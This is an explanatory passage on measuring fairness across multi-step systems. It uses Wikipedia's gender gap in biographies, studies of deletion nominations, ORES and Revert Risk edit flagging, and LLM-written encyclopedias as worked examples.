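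Processes can also interfere with each other. Dwork and Ilvento describe two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, who compete for a single space on a web page. Suppose the jobs advertiser bids for half of the qualified women and half of the qualified men. The household advertiser independently bids for 40% of the women and 20% of the men, and outbids the jobs advertiser whenever both bid for the same person. The job advertisement then reaches 30% of the qualified women and 40% of the qualified men, although the jobs advertiser bid for both groups at the same rate.

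The jobs advertiser could bid more for women until men and women saw its advertisements at the same overall rate. But if the household advertiser mainly wants to reach new mothers and will outbid anyone for them, the extra job advertisements will go to other women, and new mothers will still see hardly any. A campaign for more women's biographies could have the same weakness if it added hundreds of actresses and no engineers.

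Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately does not show whether the whole system is fair. They show that unfair components can even produce a fair system if they are combined carefully. Separate tests are still useful for locating a problem once an analyst has measured the overall result.

### Direct and systemic discrimination

The reviewers who judge drafts by their references pass on an inequality that arose before they saw the drafts. Economists have developed a method for measuring how much of a gap arises this way. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) begins with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an American court case about a company that required a high school diploma from employees who wanted to transfer to other jobs. The rule applied equally to Black and white employees, but Black employees who could do the jobs were less likely to have the diploma,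 partly because of discrimination in schools. The diploma had no bearing on the work, and the Supreme Court found the requirement discriminatory.

Bohren and colleagues call a difference in the treatment of equally qualified people "total discrimination" and divide it into two parts. Direct discrimination is the effect of group membership itself, when everything else the decision maker sees stays the same. Systemic discrimination is the rest, which arises because discrimination elsewhere, earlier or at the same time, has changed what the decision maker sees. The company's transfer rule involved only systemic discrimination.

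The same division works for Wikipedia. Imagine a group of women and men whose scientific work is equally important. Newspapers have covered 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Volunteers write articles about half of the men with coverage, 45% of the women with coverage, and nobody else. So 30% of the men and 18% of the women have articles, a gap of 12 points:

direct part = 60% × (50% − 45%) = 3 points

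systemic part = (60% − 40%) × 45% = 9 points

The direct part is the difference in how volunteers would treat the women and the men if the women had as much coverage as the men. The systemic part is the effect of changing only the coverage, with the volunteers' treatment of women held fixed.

The answer depends on what "equally qualified" means, and Bohren and colleagues insist that researchers state their choice. If press coverage is the qualification, the analyst compares only people who have it. The gap is then five points, all of it direct, and excludes the effect of the newspapers' neglect.

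*Treatment effects without multicollinearity?* (2024) applies the decomposition to earnings. It estimates that total discrimination costs Black workers $3,740 a year, of which $2,230 is direct. The remaining $1,510, or about 40%, is systemic.

Bohren and colleagues also measured the two parts in an experiment with hiring managers, who rated three sets of CVs. The first set had distinctively white names and the second had distinctively Black names, but work experience in both was drawn from the same distribution. The third set also had distinctively Black names, but less work experience, to match the discrimination that an earlier study had found in entry-level hiring. Ratings for the first and second sets hardly differed, so there was little direct discrimination. The third set scored about a fifth of a standard deviation below the first, and most of that difference was systemic.

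The managers knew about the earlier discrimination and how it had affected the CVs, but they did not correct for it. In a second experiment, participants predicted other people's performance from assessments they knew might be biased. They made no significant correction either, even though accurate predictions earned them money. These results give reason to doubt that telling Wikipedia's editors about bias in newspapers would do much by itself.

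Field experiments in the published version of the paper (Bohren et al., 2025) show how such effects build up. Employers discriminated more against inexperienced Black workers, which made it harder for them to get the experience that employers later rewarded. Something similar could happen to a scientist without a Wikipedia page. Having a page seems to bring economists more press coverage, which editors then count towards notability.

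A researcher could adapt the experiment with CVs by asking editors to assess invented drafts. One set would describe men, another women with the same sources, and a third women with the sources that women of similar achievement typically have. Unlike a study of existing articles, this would separate the editors' own preferences from those of the press. It would not show whom volunteers think of writing about.

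### Who gets nominated

Most research on the separate steps concerns deletion. Tripodi's *Ms. Categorized* (2021) examined more than 20,000 Wikipedia biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020. Hickey's *Francesca Tripodi on Wikipedia's gender gap* reports that women's share of all biographies rose from 16.83% to 18.25% over these years, while their share of the nominations was consistently above 25% a month and reached 41% in April 2017.

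If women have 18% of the biographies and 25% of the nominations, an editor is about 1.5 times as likely to nominate a given woman's biography as a given man's. A summary from Tripodi's research centre gives the figure as one in four women's biographies facing nomination in several years, which appears to confuse two rates. A quarter of the nominations were for women's biographies, but only a small fraction of women's biographies are ever nominated.

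Comparing nominations with all existing biographies is also a problem because editors often examine new articles more closely than old ones, and women's biographies are newer on average. If editors nominated only new articles and ignored gender, women's share of nominations would match their share of new biographies, which is about what Tripodi found.

*Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2025) deals with this problem by using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment. An article "survives" until somebody nominates it. The method compares articles at the same age and correctly accounts for those that nobody had nominated when the study ended in November 2023. The data cover 1,975,779 biographies and go back to Wikipedia's start in 2001.

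In the main result, women's biographies that had not yet been nominated were 26% more likely to be nominated next than men's of the same article age (a hazard ratio of 1.26). The comparison adjusts for the article's creation date and whether its subject was alive, recently dead or historical (born before 1907). The difference was 20% for living people and 78% for historical figures, though editors nominated historical figures of either gender much less often than living people. Women had no disadvantage in Wikipedia's earliest years but have had one consistently since 2006.

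Faster nomination for deletion matters because articles usually improve with time. Two days after volunteers created an article on the computer scientist Katie Bouman, someone nominated it. Editors rejected the proposal in an hour and 17 minutes, but an article on a less famous woman might not attract defenders so quickly.

The hazard ratio does not prove that editors apply a stricter standard to women, because the analysis does not adjust for how notable the subjects were, how good the articles were, or who wrote them. Volunteers often add women's biographies at edit-a-thons, events where newcomers write articles together, and editors may be quicker to nominate newcomers' work. Tripodi attended such events and saw editors flag biographies while their authors were still there, but those editors may have been reacting to the authors' inexperience.

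### What happens in the discussions

Among biographies nominated for deletion, women's were more likely to survive than men's. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, discussions ended in deletion for 45.9% of the women's biographies and 52.4% of the men's. Tripodi had also found this pattern, and concluded that nominators were "miscategorizing" notable women as not notable.

That explanation is plausible, but it relies on the same kind of outcome test as the finding that women with articles are more famous than men with articles. Women's biographies could also survive more often because volunteers organise to defend them and add sources during the discussion, in which case the nominators might have used the same standard for everyone. To distinguish the explanations, a researcher would have to compare the articles as they were on the day of nomination.

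Combining the two steps shows how much difference deletion makes. These rates come from Huq and Ciampaglia's counts:

| | Women's biographies | Men's biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Nominated, as a share of all | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Deleted, as a share of those with a known outcome | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Deleted, as a share of all | 2.4% | 2.0% |

The discussions offset only part of the difference in nominations. If editors had deleted women's biographies at the same overall rate as men's, they would have deleted about 1,700 fewer of them, out of some 391,000. That would have raised women's share of all biographies by less than 0.1 percentage points.

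The true effect could be larger. Huq and Ciampaglia warn that their data omit most of the articles editors nominated, possibly including many biographies. The data also cover only public discussions, while Wikipedia has faster procedures for clear cases and for proposals that nobody opposes. But deletion would have to be many times more unequal than in these figures to explain why men have four times as many biographies. Adams et al. reached a similar conclusion about sociologists. They found no sign that editors were more likely to delete women's pages, and wrote that the main problem was the absence of those pages in the first place.

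Debates that ended in the deletion of a woman's biography took longer than those about men, even when Huq and Ciampaglia adjusted for the number of participants and messages. Deletion rates do not capture this difference, which Huq and Ciampaglia interpret as a sign of greater disagreement. They also cite research on German Wikipedia that found debates about women were longer and more controversial. The extra time is a burden on the people who defend the articles. But a fast deletion is not necessarily fair, and the longer debates could also mean that editors took more care over women's biographies.

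Some discussions end with editors merging a biography into another article or replacing it with a link to one. For women's biographies, the other article was a man's biography in about 20% of these cases, while for men's biographies it was a woman's in fewer than 2%. Huq and Ciampaglia shuffled the destinations at random and found that the larger number of men's biographies could not explain the difference.

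Only 1,347 of the women's biographies ended in a merger or a link, and roughly 270 of those went to a man's biography. In some of these cases the woman may have had little independent coverage. The pattern still matters for the choice of outcome, because if Ŷ records only whether a person has her own article, it has the same value for a chemist whose work now fills a section of her husband's biography as for a chemist whom Wikipedia never mentions.

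### A disputed study of academics

Lemieux and colleagues examined 843 nominations from 2017 to 2020, comparing the academics whose biographies editors kept with those whose biographies they deleted. They measured each person's online presence, mainly by mentions in the news. White men whose biographies editors kept had a significantly higher median score than white men whose biographies they deleted. The difference was not significant for white women or for people of colour. Lemieux and colleagues concluded that editors apply the notability guidelines unevenly. They also found that editors labelled women "too soon", meaning not yet notable, at later career stages than men.

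In *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions*, a long critique published in *The Signpost* in 2023, XOR'easter and Bayer object that the score measures something editors are not supposed to use. Lemieux and colleagues describe a "search engine test" for notability, but Wikipedia warns editors, on the page with that name, never to rely on the number of search results. The professor test applies to academics instead. "Too soon" comes from an informal essay, and one editor quoted in the study explained that he uses the phrase to encourage a later attempt.

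The statistical objection is more serious. The sample had 419 white men but only 69 women of colour, and a difference is harder to detect in a small group. The gap in median scores between kept and deleted biographies was larger among women of colour than among white men. The lack of a significant result for women of colour therefore does not show that online presence mattered less for them.

The critics are Wikipedia editors and have an interest in defending their own procedures, but readers can check these points for themselves. XOR'easter and Bayer also found that the study compared a woman with at most ten papers to a man with an h-index of 44 as if they were at similar stages. They call for a retraction. Their critique does not show that editors treat academics fairly, because flaws in a study that found bias are not evidence of equal treatment. The study also includes only people whom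 somebody had already nominated, so even a sound version could not detect bias in who gets nominated.

### When one step changes another

The arithmetic in the first example treats the steps as independent, but people who write articles know that others may delete their work. Bohren and colleagues tested a similar situation in the laboratory. Participants chose how hard to work and received payments from two companies, one of which openly paid members of one group less for the same effort. Members of that group worked less, so the other company, which treated everyone alike, paid them less too.

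If volunteers expect to have to defend women's biographies against deletion, they may write fewer of them. The step-by-step calculation would attribute those missing articles to the writing step, even though the threat of deletion caused them. The small direct effect of deletion is therefore a lower limit on its total effect. Tripodi's interviews and observations suggest that defending articles wears people down, but they do not show how many articles go unwritten as a result.

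Damadi maps influences of this kind across Wikipedia as a network of causes. His diagram distinguishes links that earlier research has documented from links that he believes exist but has not found stated there. His explanations also show that some of the links rest on assumptions:

| Cause | Effect | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time or confidence, an unwelcoming atmosphere, an awkward interface | Few women edit | Documented in several studies |
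| Few women edit | Few articles about women | Assumes that women write about women more often than men do |
| Notability rules and deletion | Few articles about women | Documented, though researchers dispute its size |
| Few women edit | Biased portrayals of women remain | Assumes that women would correct them |
| Few women edit | Notability rules stay biased | Conjectured |
| Few articles on subjects that interest women | Few women edit | Conjectured |

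Damadi also links participation to the excessive policing of edits made by people without accounts, but he cannot say whether this discourages women in particular because he does not know these editors' gender.

The last row of the table is crucial because it would turn a chain of causes into a loop. If few women edit, Wikipedia has fewer articles on subjects that interest them, so women who visit may decide that the site is not for them, and fewer become editors. Without this link, low participation still leads to thin coverage and biased portrayals, but these do not reduce participation further. Damadi does not list biased portrayals as a cause of low participation, although a woman who reads demeaning biographies might well decide not to contribute.

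How much a loop matters depends on its strength. Say an outside cause, such as women having less free time, creates a shortfall of four points in coverage. If each point of shortfall discourages enough editors to create another half a point, the total is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8 points. In general,

total shortfall = initial shortfall ÷ (1 − k)

where k is the additional shortfall that each point creates, and is less than 1. With k at 0.5, the loop doubles the original problem. With k at 0.1, it adds less than half a point. Damadi leaves the testing of the conjectured links to future work, so nobody can yet say which case is closer to reality.

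The same multiplication applies to improvements. *What Makes Systemic Discrimination, "Systemic?"* (2024) calls using it this way "exploiting" the mechanism, as opposed to "disrupting" it. With k at 0.5, volunteers who added one point of coverage would eventually gain two, because the better coverage would attract new editors. Breaking the loop would remove the four points the loop had added, but also this extra point. *Pipeline Interventions* (2020) argues for designing such remedies across the whole process where possible. Its example is the shortage of women among computer science professors, which universities can hardly correct through hiring alone when the inequality starts in school or earlier.

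### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot of Wikipedia cannot show when a gap arose or how long it lasted. Donna Strickland shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Physics with two men whose Wikipedia articles dated from 2005. A snapshot from the day before the announcement would show articles for two of the three laureates, and one from a year later would show articles for all three. Neither would show that the men's articles had been available for 13 years longer than hers.

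Individual outcomes can also be reversed. Editors deleted the biography of Clarice Phelps, a nuclear chemist, once in February 2019 and twice that April, then restored it in February 2020, so the outcome recorded for her depends on the date of the snapshot. Such reversals are common enough to affect the statistics. Huq and Ciampaglia found 28,244 entries that volunteers had recreated after an earlier deletion, and counted only each person's first nomination.

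A better measure would divide the number of years each notable person had an article by the number of years that person was notable. Men and women could have equal coverage today but very different scores on this measure if volunteers had written the men's articles ten years earlier. Calculating this would require knowing when each person became notable, which is even harder to establish than whether they are notable now.

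Wikipedia's logs supply the other dates. They record when someone created an article, when someone nominated it for deletion and how the discussion ended, which probably helps explain why researchers have studied deletion so closely. To study the writing step, which seems to matter most, researchers would have to take a list of people from a source outside Wikipedia and track over several years when each person gets an article and when, if ever, they lose it.

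## What changes when a machine-learning model is one part of the system?

People edit around 16 Wikipedia pages every second, according to *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023). Volunteers known as patrollers check new edits for vandalism and honest mistakes, but there are too many to read, so they use software to decide where to look first. For years their main tool was ORES (the Objective Revision Evaluation Service), a set of machine-learning models that score edits and articles.

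ORES gives each edit a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the edit is damaging. Its training data combined edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them with edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. On the page that lists recent changes, a yellow, orange or red dot appears beside an edit whose score exceeds one of three thresholds. Yellow means "maybe damaging", orange "likely damaging" and red "very likely damaging". A patroller then decides whether to revert the edit. The list also shows whether the editor has an account, and whether a registered editor has created a user page, Wikipedia's version of a profile.

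ORES is a classifier that flags edits with coloured dots, but patrollers decide which edits to revert. They could correct for biased flags, or they could introduce bias by acting on unbiased flags only when the editor looked suspicious. In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, Nathan TeBlunthuis, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Halfaker therefore applied the fairness criteria to the reverts.

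### A biased model and a narrower gap

The main comparison is between registered editors and people who edit without logging in. Account status isn't a social category like gender or race, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues accept that a community may choose to treat the lack of an account as a warning sign. They worry about "overprofiling", in which patrollers concentrate on people without accounts and overlook similar damage by everyone else.

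To find out whether the dots changed this, TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold. Comparing all edits with dots to all edits without them would be misleading, because the flagged edits are worse. If the threshold is 0.60, an edit scoring 0.61 gets a dot and one scoring 0.59 does not, but they are about equally likely to be damaging, so a sudden jump in reverts at the threshold is probably an effect of the dot. This method, which economists call regression discontinuity, would fail if vandals could tailor their edits to score just under the threshold. They would gain little by doing so, since patrollers can still find an edit that has no dot.

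The data came from 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. An edit counted as reverted if someone other than its author undid it within 48 hours. The percentages below are estimates for English Wikipedia from a statistical model of all 23 editions.

| Flag | Editors | Reverted just below the threshold | Reverted just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe damaging | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
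| Maybe damaging | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| Likely damaging | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| Likely damaging | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |

Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, patrollers reverted unregistered editors more than twice as often as registered editors whose edits had similar scores. Just above it, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to fewer than six. At the red threshold, the flag had a slightly larger effect on unregistered editors, but some language editions run bots that revert edits at that level, so the result is weaker evidence of how patrollers behave.

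According to a January 2026 summary of *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* on Hill's blog, the narrowing happened because patrollers already checked unregistered editors' work with or without a dot. The dots therefore mostly alerted them to damage by registered editors that they would otherwise have missed.

This happened even though ORES itself is biased against unregistered editors. TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared its scores with the volunteers' labels and found that it overestimated the risk from these editors. The original gap was therefore worse than it looks, because at any given score, unregistered editors' edits were less damaging on average than registered editors' edits, yet patrollers still reverted them twice as often.

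For the same reason, equal revert rates at the same score would not be equal treatment. Suppose that among edits scoring 0.6, 60% of those by registered editors are damaging, compared with 45% of those by unregistered editors. If patrollers revert half of each group's edits, they must be reverting some good edits by unregistered editors and leaving some damaging edits by registered editors in place.

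TeBlunthuis and colleagues argue that the model's bias runs in the wrong direction to explain their result. That is convincing for the gap below the threshold, but less so for the size of the jumps. If fewer of the flagged edits by unregistered people are damaging, patrollers who look closely will find less to revert, so some of the difference between the jumps might appear even if patrollers ignored account status. The method also cannot isolate the effect of having an account, because people choose whether to register, whereas the side of a threshold an edit falls on is more or less random.

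User pages gave the opposite result. Among registered editors at the "maybe damaging" threshold, a flag raised the revert rate from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a user page, but only from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one, so the gap between the two groups grew from under two percentage points to almost 11. Patrollers may have paid little attention to missing user pages until a flag made them suspicious. The two higher thresholds showed no detectable difference, but there was little data, since only 687 edits near the red threshold came from editors with user pages.

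### The gap across all edits

TeBlunthuis and colleagues describe the narrower gap between registered and unregistered editors as a gain in demographic parity. Strictly, it is a gain in conditional statistical parity, because the comparison covers only edits with nearly the same score. Demographic parity compares all of each group's edits, and a biased model can also affect that overall gap by flagging one group far more often.

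Trokhymovych and colleagues found that, in a week of edits from July 2022, ORES classified unregistered editors' edits as damaging at 20 times the rate for registered editors' edits. But patrollers reverted unregistered editors' edits at about eight times the rate for registered editors' edits.

Suppose unregistered and registered editors each make 10,000 edits, and ORES flags 2,000 of the unregistered editors' edits and 100 of the registered editors', a ratio of 20. If each flag has the effect estimated at the "likely damaging" threshold, the flags cause 334 extra reverts of unregistered editors (16.7% of 2,000) and 29 of registered editors (29% of 100). Patrollers now treat the two groups' flagged edits more alike, but the overall revert rate has risen by 3.3 percentage points for unregistered editors and 0.3 for registered editors, widening the gap by three points.

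The real effect could be smaller or even go the other way. Patrollers who spend time on flagged edits have less time for other edits, and they may stop reverting some of the harmless edits they used to find by searching for people without accounts. TeBlunthuis and colleagues tried to compare revert rates before and after ORES was introduced, but the rates fluctuated too much from month to month to show an effect. They recommend that communities run planned experiments when introducing such tools.

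### When a third person undoes the revert

In this setting the favourable outcome is that an edit stays, so equal opportunity requires that good edits have the same chance of surviving whoever made them. Testing this requires knowing which edits were good. TeBlunthuis and colleagues needed this information for millions of edits in 23 languages, so they inferred it from whether reverts were later undone. If someone other than the original editor and the patroller undid a revert, the researchers called the revert "controversial" and treated it as a sign that the edit had been good.

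The flags' estimated effect on the share of reverts that were controversial was about the same for registered and unregistered editors, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. The comparison by user page was just as inconclusive.

A larger problem is that the measurement does not match the criterion. Equal opportunity starts from the good edits and asks what share of them patrollers reverted. The study started from the reverted edits and asked what share of them had been good. That comparison is closer to predictive parity, with a revert as the outcome. The two can give very different answers:

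| | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|
| Good edits | 700 | 950 |
| Damaging edits | 300 | 50 |
| Good edits reverted | 60 | 10 |
| Damaging edits reverted | 240 | 40 |
| Share of reverts that were mistakes | 20% | 20% |
| Share of good edits reverted | 8.6% | 1.1% |

In both groups, one revert in five is a mistake, so predictive parity holds. But a good edit by an unregistered editor is about eight times as likely to be reverted as a good edit by a registered editor.

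The distinction also changes the meaning of a result from TeBlunthuis and colleagues. For unregistered editors, being flagged as "likely damaging" reduced the share of reverts that were controversial from 3.08% to 2.81%. TeBlunthuis and colleagues take this as evidence that flags lower the rate at which patrollers revert good edits. However, the flag also raised the number of reverts by half. Out of every 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the flagging threshold, patrollers reverted 335, and about ten of those reverts were controversial. Just above it, they reverted 502, and about 14 were controversial. The edits on each side were almost equally good, so by the study's own measure a good edit was more likely to be reverted if it had a flag.

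Registered editors probably faced more wrongful reverts, since their total reverts nearly tripled. If about 3% of their reverts were controversial both below and above the threshold, controversial reverts rose from about five to 13 per 1,000 edits. The flags would then have brought the groups closer to equal opportunity mainly by levelling down, that is, by exposing registered editors to more wrongful reverts.

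Counting every surviving edit as good could bias a direct measurement of equal opportunity, because some damaging edits survive only because nobody noticed them. If patrollers check registered editors less, more of these unnoticed edits will come from registered editors. That group would then appear to have made more good edits than it did, and patrollers would seem more lenient towards its good work than they are.

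The stand-in for truth is also flawed, because a wrongly reverted edit counts as good only if a third person sees the revert and cares enough to undo it. That is less likely on an obscure page. It may also be less likely for an unregistered editor, if the third person shares the patroller's suspicions. Suppose patrollers wrongly revert 100 edits from each group, and other editors restore 30 by registered people and 15 by unregistered people. In the data, patrollers would appear to have made half as many mistakes with unregistered editors, when they actually made the same number.

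A third person can also be wrong. In an edit war, people with opposing views repeatedly undo each other's work, and the person who undoes a revert may simply be on the other side. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed many such edits from their data because they could not reliably tell which side was doing the damage.

Wikipedia's developers use the same stand-in. A task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public site where they plan their work, describes counting how often people undo a bot's reverts, and gives an estimated "false positive rate" of about 1% for one such bot, Automoderator. This rate is also a share of reverts, so it does not show what proportion of good edits the bot removes.

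### Larger and smaller Wikipedias

A Wikipedia with a few dozen regular editors may use the flags differently from the English edition. Wang and Zhu (2022), in *How are ML-Based Online Content Moderation Systems Actually Used*, applied the same method to four million edits from 17 language editions, also from 2019 and 2020. They classed an edition as small if it received fewer than 100,000 new edits a month and as large if it received more than 500,000.

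In small communities, being flagged at the lowest threshold had a clear effect, while being flagged at the highest had no detectable effect. The reverse was true in large communities. Wang and Zhu suggest that patrollers on a busy Wikipedia focus on removing the worst vandalism quickly, while those on a quiet one have time to check anything that might be wrong. At the two lower thresholds, flags also had less effect on articles that many people were already editing, presumably because those people would have noticed the damage anyway.

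The effect on fairness varied too. At the lowest threshold, the change in the odds of a revert was as follows:

| Size of Wikipedia | Unregistered editors | Registered editors | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Up 30% | Up 159% | Narrowed |
| Medium | Up 6% | Down 10% | Widened |
| Large | Down 3% | Down 1% | No detectable change |

At the two higher thresholds, Wang and Zhu found no significant difference between registered and unregistered editors. They point out that unregistered editors made over 90% of the edits near the highest threshold, so the flags could reveal little damage by registered editors.

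This conflicts with the earlier study, which found its largest narrowing at the middle threshold. Hill's blog says that the follow-up replicated much of the original work, and both studies found that flags increase reverts. But *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* found that a "maybe damaging" flag more than tripled the odds of a revert, whereas Wang and Zhu estimate an increase of about 2%.

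Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but it may have arisen because the thresholds changed over time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server records to find the threshold in force when each edit was made. Wang and Zhu describe thresholds that differ between Wikipedias but do not mention changes over time. If Wang and Zhu used out-of-date thresholds for some edits, they would have placed those edits on the wrong side of the threshold, and the jump would look smaller than it was. That might also explain the odd result that flags made patrollers on medium-sized Wikipedias less likely to revert registered editors.

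The larger estimate is also puzzling because the yellow dots, which patrollers saw only if they changed their settings, produced the biggest increase in the odds of a revert. Until someone reconciles the two sets of estimates, the drop in the gap from 18 points to six is better read as evidence that a biased model can make a system fairer than as a measure of how much it usually does.

### The models that replaced ORES

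Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia's servers, has since moved its models to a new service called Lift Wing. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* says that the old ORES models still run there alongside the newer Revert Risk models, which the foundation offers as a more accurate alternative. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, developers planned to show patrollers the new scores in addition to the old flags, starting with a single threshold of 0.95. A later plan on Wikimedia Phabricator extends the filters to Wikipedias that never had the older models, with thresholds calculated for each one.

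Trokhymovych and colleagues built a model of this new type that covers 47 languages and tested versions of it against ORES. In the table below, accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen reverted edit higher than a randomly chosen edit that survived. Random scores would give an accuracy of 0.5.

| Model | Uses information about the editor | Accuracy | Predicted revert rate, unregistered ÷ registered |
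|---|---|---|---|
| ORES | Yes | 0.84 | 20.0 |
| New model, edit only | No | 0.84 | 3.1 |
| New model, full version | Yes | 0.88 | 9.5 |
| Patrollers' actual reverts | | | 7.9 |

A crude rule that flags every edit by an unregistered user and no others scores 0.75, which shows that much of the prediction can come from account status alone. Account status was also the most influential feature in the full version of the new model.

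Trokhymovych and colleagues treat 7.9 as the right ratio and conclude that the full version is much less biased than ORES. Their standard is that a model should predict reverts for each group about as often as patrollers make them, whereas demographic parity would require a ratio of 1. But if patrollers revert unregistered editors too readily, some of that 7.9 reflects overprofiling, and a model that matches it has learned to overprofile. The version that uses no information about the editor predicts reverts as well as ORES does, with a ratio of about three. The full version is more accurate, but some of the improvement may come from predicting the patrollers' prejudices.

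Changing the model also changed the standard for judging whether a prediction is correct. ORES predicts whether an edit is damaging, and volunteers labelled many of its example edits without seeing who had made them. The new models predict whether somebody will revert the edit, so the standard becomes the patrollers' own decisions. The older standard is better for testing fairness, but ORES still relied heavily on account status.

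Reverts also depend partly on earlier flags. The new model learned from edits made in the first half of 2022, when patrollers were using ORES. An edit that scored just over a threshold then was more likely to be reverted than an equally good one just under it, so the old thresholds may have influenced which edits the new model rates as risky. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025), a paper on detecting vandalism in Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, warns that a model that unfairly reverts newcomers' edits could reduce the number of editors in the long term.

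Some Wikipedias now use Automoderator, a program that reverts edits by itself when their Revert Risk score is high enough. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, each Wikipedia that uses it has been able to choose between two models since November 2025. A single classifier's output then determines whether Automoderator reverts an edit, so an analyst can apply group fairness criteria to that classifier directly. The result would still cover only part of the system, because patrollers judge the edits that Automoderator leaves alone and anybody can restore the ones it removes.

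### Editing without an account since 2025

The flagging study describes Wikipedia when it showed an unregistered editor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, beside each edit. The Signpost reported that this would end on English Wikipedia on 4 November 2025, though administrators and some other trusted users would still be able to see the addresses. Everyone else now sees a generated name such as "~2025-01234-78" (Bri, Soni and Oltrepier, 2025, *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends*). More than a thousand other Wikimedia sites had already made the change.

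These "temporary accounts" hide the clues to a person's location that an IP address can give, but their easily recognised names still show that the person has no permanent account. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Revert Risk models treat temporary accounts the same as unregistered editors for now.

So far the change seems to have had little effect on who edits. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compares the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after it on four large sites, including English Wikipedia, and checks the difference against earlier years. The numbers of edits and new accounts did not change significantly, nor did the proportion of edits by people who were not logged in. The analysis did not examine whether patrollers reverted these people's edits more or less often.

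A newer change may matter more for comparing the groups. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) announced that from June 2026, people who start to edit on a phone without logging in would see a message meant to encourage them more clearly to create an account. In a trial, the message increased account creation by 27%.

If the more careful unregistered editors are the ones who sign up, revert rates could rise for both groups even though patrollers behave exactly as before. Suppose registered editors make 1,000 edits, of which patrollers revert 50 (5%), and unregistered editors make 200, of which patrollers revert 56 (28%). Some of the unregistered editors, who made 50 of those edits and had five reverted, then create accounts. Moving their edits to the registered group raises the revert rate to 5.2% for registered editors and 34% for unregistered editors. A researcher would have to follow the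 same people over time or compare edits of similar quality to avoid mistaking this for harsher treatment.

### Does a language model restore a single author?

The programs discussed so far judge what people write, but a language model, a program that produces text in response to instructions, can also write the articles. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia whose articles come from the company's language model, Grok. Unlike Wikipedia, such an encyclopedia appears to have one identifiable system that determines who gets an article and what the article contains.

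Including a language model in the system makes an important test possible. An auditor with access to the model can ask it to write about the same career twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's. Any consistent difference between the two versions would be direct discrimination by the model.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) explains why such tests are limited. A realistic version of a person with a different gender or background would differ in more than the words an auditor can see and change. For example, if a university refused a chemist a laboratory because she was a woman, swapping the pronouns in an account of her life would produce a man's biography that makes no sense. A developer also cannot make the model ignore gender by deleting it from the training text, because gender is present in almost everything people write, and large language models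 (LLMs) can often infer it when nobody has stated it.

Anthis and colleagues' main objection to applying group fairness criteria is that a general-purpose model has no obvious reference population. A court can check a program like COMPAS against the defendants in its district, but the same language model may write emails, assess CVs and answer medical questions for people all over the world. They cite a proof that no useful model can be fair across every population it might be applied to. The uses also conflict, since a lender may want to exclude information about gender that a doctor needs.

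This is a strong argument against certifying a language model as fair in general, but a much weaker one against auditing an encyclopedia that a model has written. The encyclopedia is one specific use of the model, and Anthis and colleagues recommend evaluating models in specific contexts. An auditor could take the census of American biologists, look up each of them in the encyclopedia, and compare women and men with similar records, as researchers have done for Wikipedia. Choosing the reference population would be as debatable as before, but no harder.

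Such an audit might find a larger gap than on Wikipedia even if the program treated women and men identically. In the earlier example, newspapers had covered 60% of the men and 40% of equally accomplished women, and volunteers had written articles about 30% of the men and 18% of the women. A program could write about everyone with newspaper coverage, so 60% of the men and 40% of the women would have articles. That would eliminate direct discrimination, but the gap would grow from 12 percentage points to 20, all of it due to the newspapers. Women would still be better off than before, because more of them would have articles and their rate would rise from 60% of the men's to 67%.

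People also remain involved at every stage. Volunteers and journalists wrote much of the text from which language models learn, and a company's staff decide which sources the program may use and when it should decline to write. If the encyclopedia uses one model to choose subjects, a second to write and a third to check facts, the whole system can be unfair even if each model is fair, just as it can be with human reviewers. Anthis and colleagues make this point about systems that combine a text model with an image generator.

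They also note that a language model can answer a question without sending the reader to the websites that supplied the information. Criteria that require equal exposure for the people who produce content then become pointless, because none of them get any. This could happen to the volunteers whose articles help train a model, whether they are men or women.

Even when an encyclopedia has a single author, outsiders may not be able to examine that author's work. TeBlunthuis and colleagues could study the flags because Wikipedia publishes every edit and Wikimedia keeps records of the scores and thresholds. Even so, ORES was hard to audit. *ORES-Inspect*, a paper about an auditing tool, mentions how hard it is to find relevant errors, show that they form a pattern and persuade the designers to fix it. A company that publishes an AI-written encyclopedia may keep its instructions, sources and list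 of rejected subjects private. Anthis and colleagues want developers to share how people actually use their models and how the models respond. Without that information, an auditor can compare the finished articles but cannot tell whether a woman is missing because the program rejected her or because nobody entered her name.

Wikipedia has taken a more cautious approach to machine-written text. The English edition restricts writing articles with language models, and since August 2025 its administrators have been able to delete pages that show clear signs of coming from a model without human review, without the usual week of discussion. According to The Decoder's *Generative AI will help Wikipedia editors moderate, translate, and onboard newcomers*, the Wikimedia Foundation's strategy prioritizes moderation tools over tools for generating content, for fear that new text would arrive faster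 than editors could check it.

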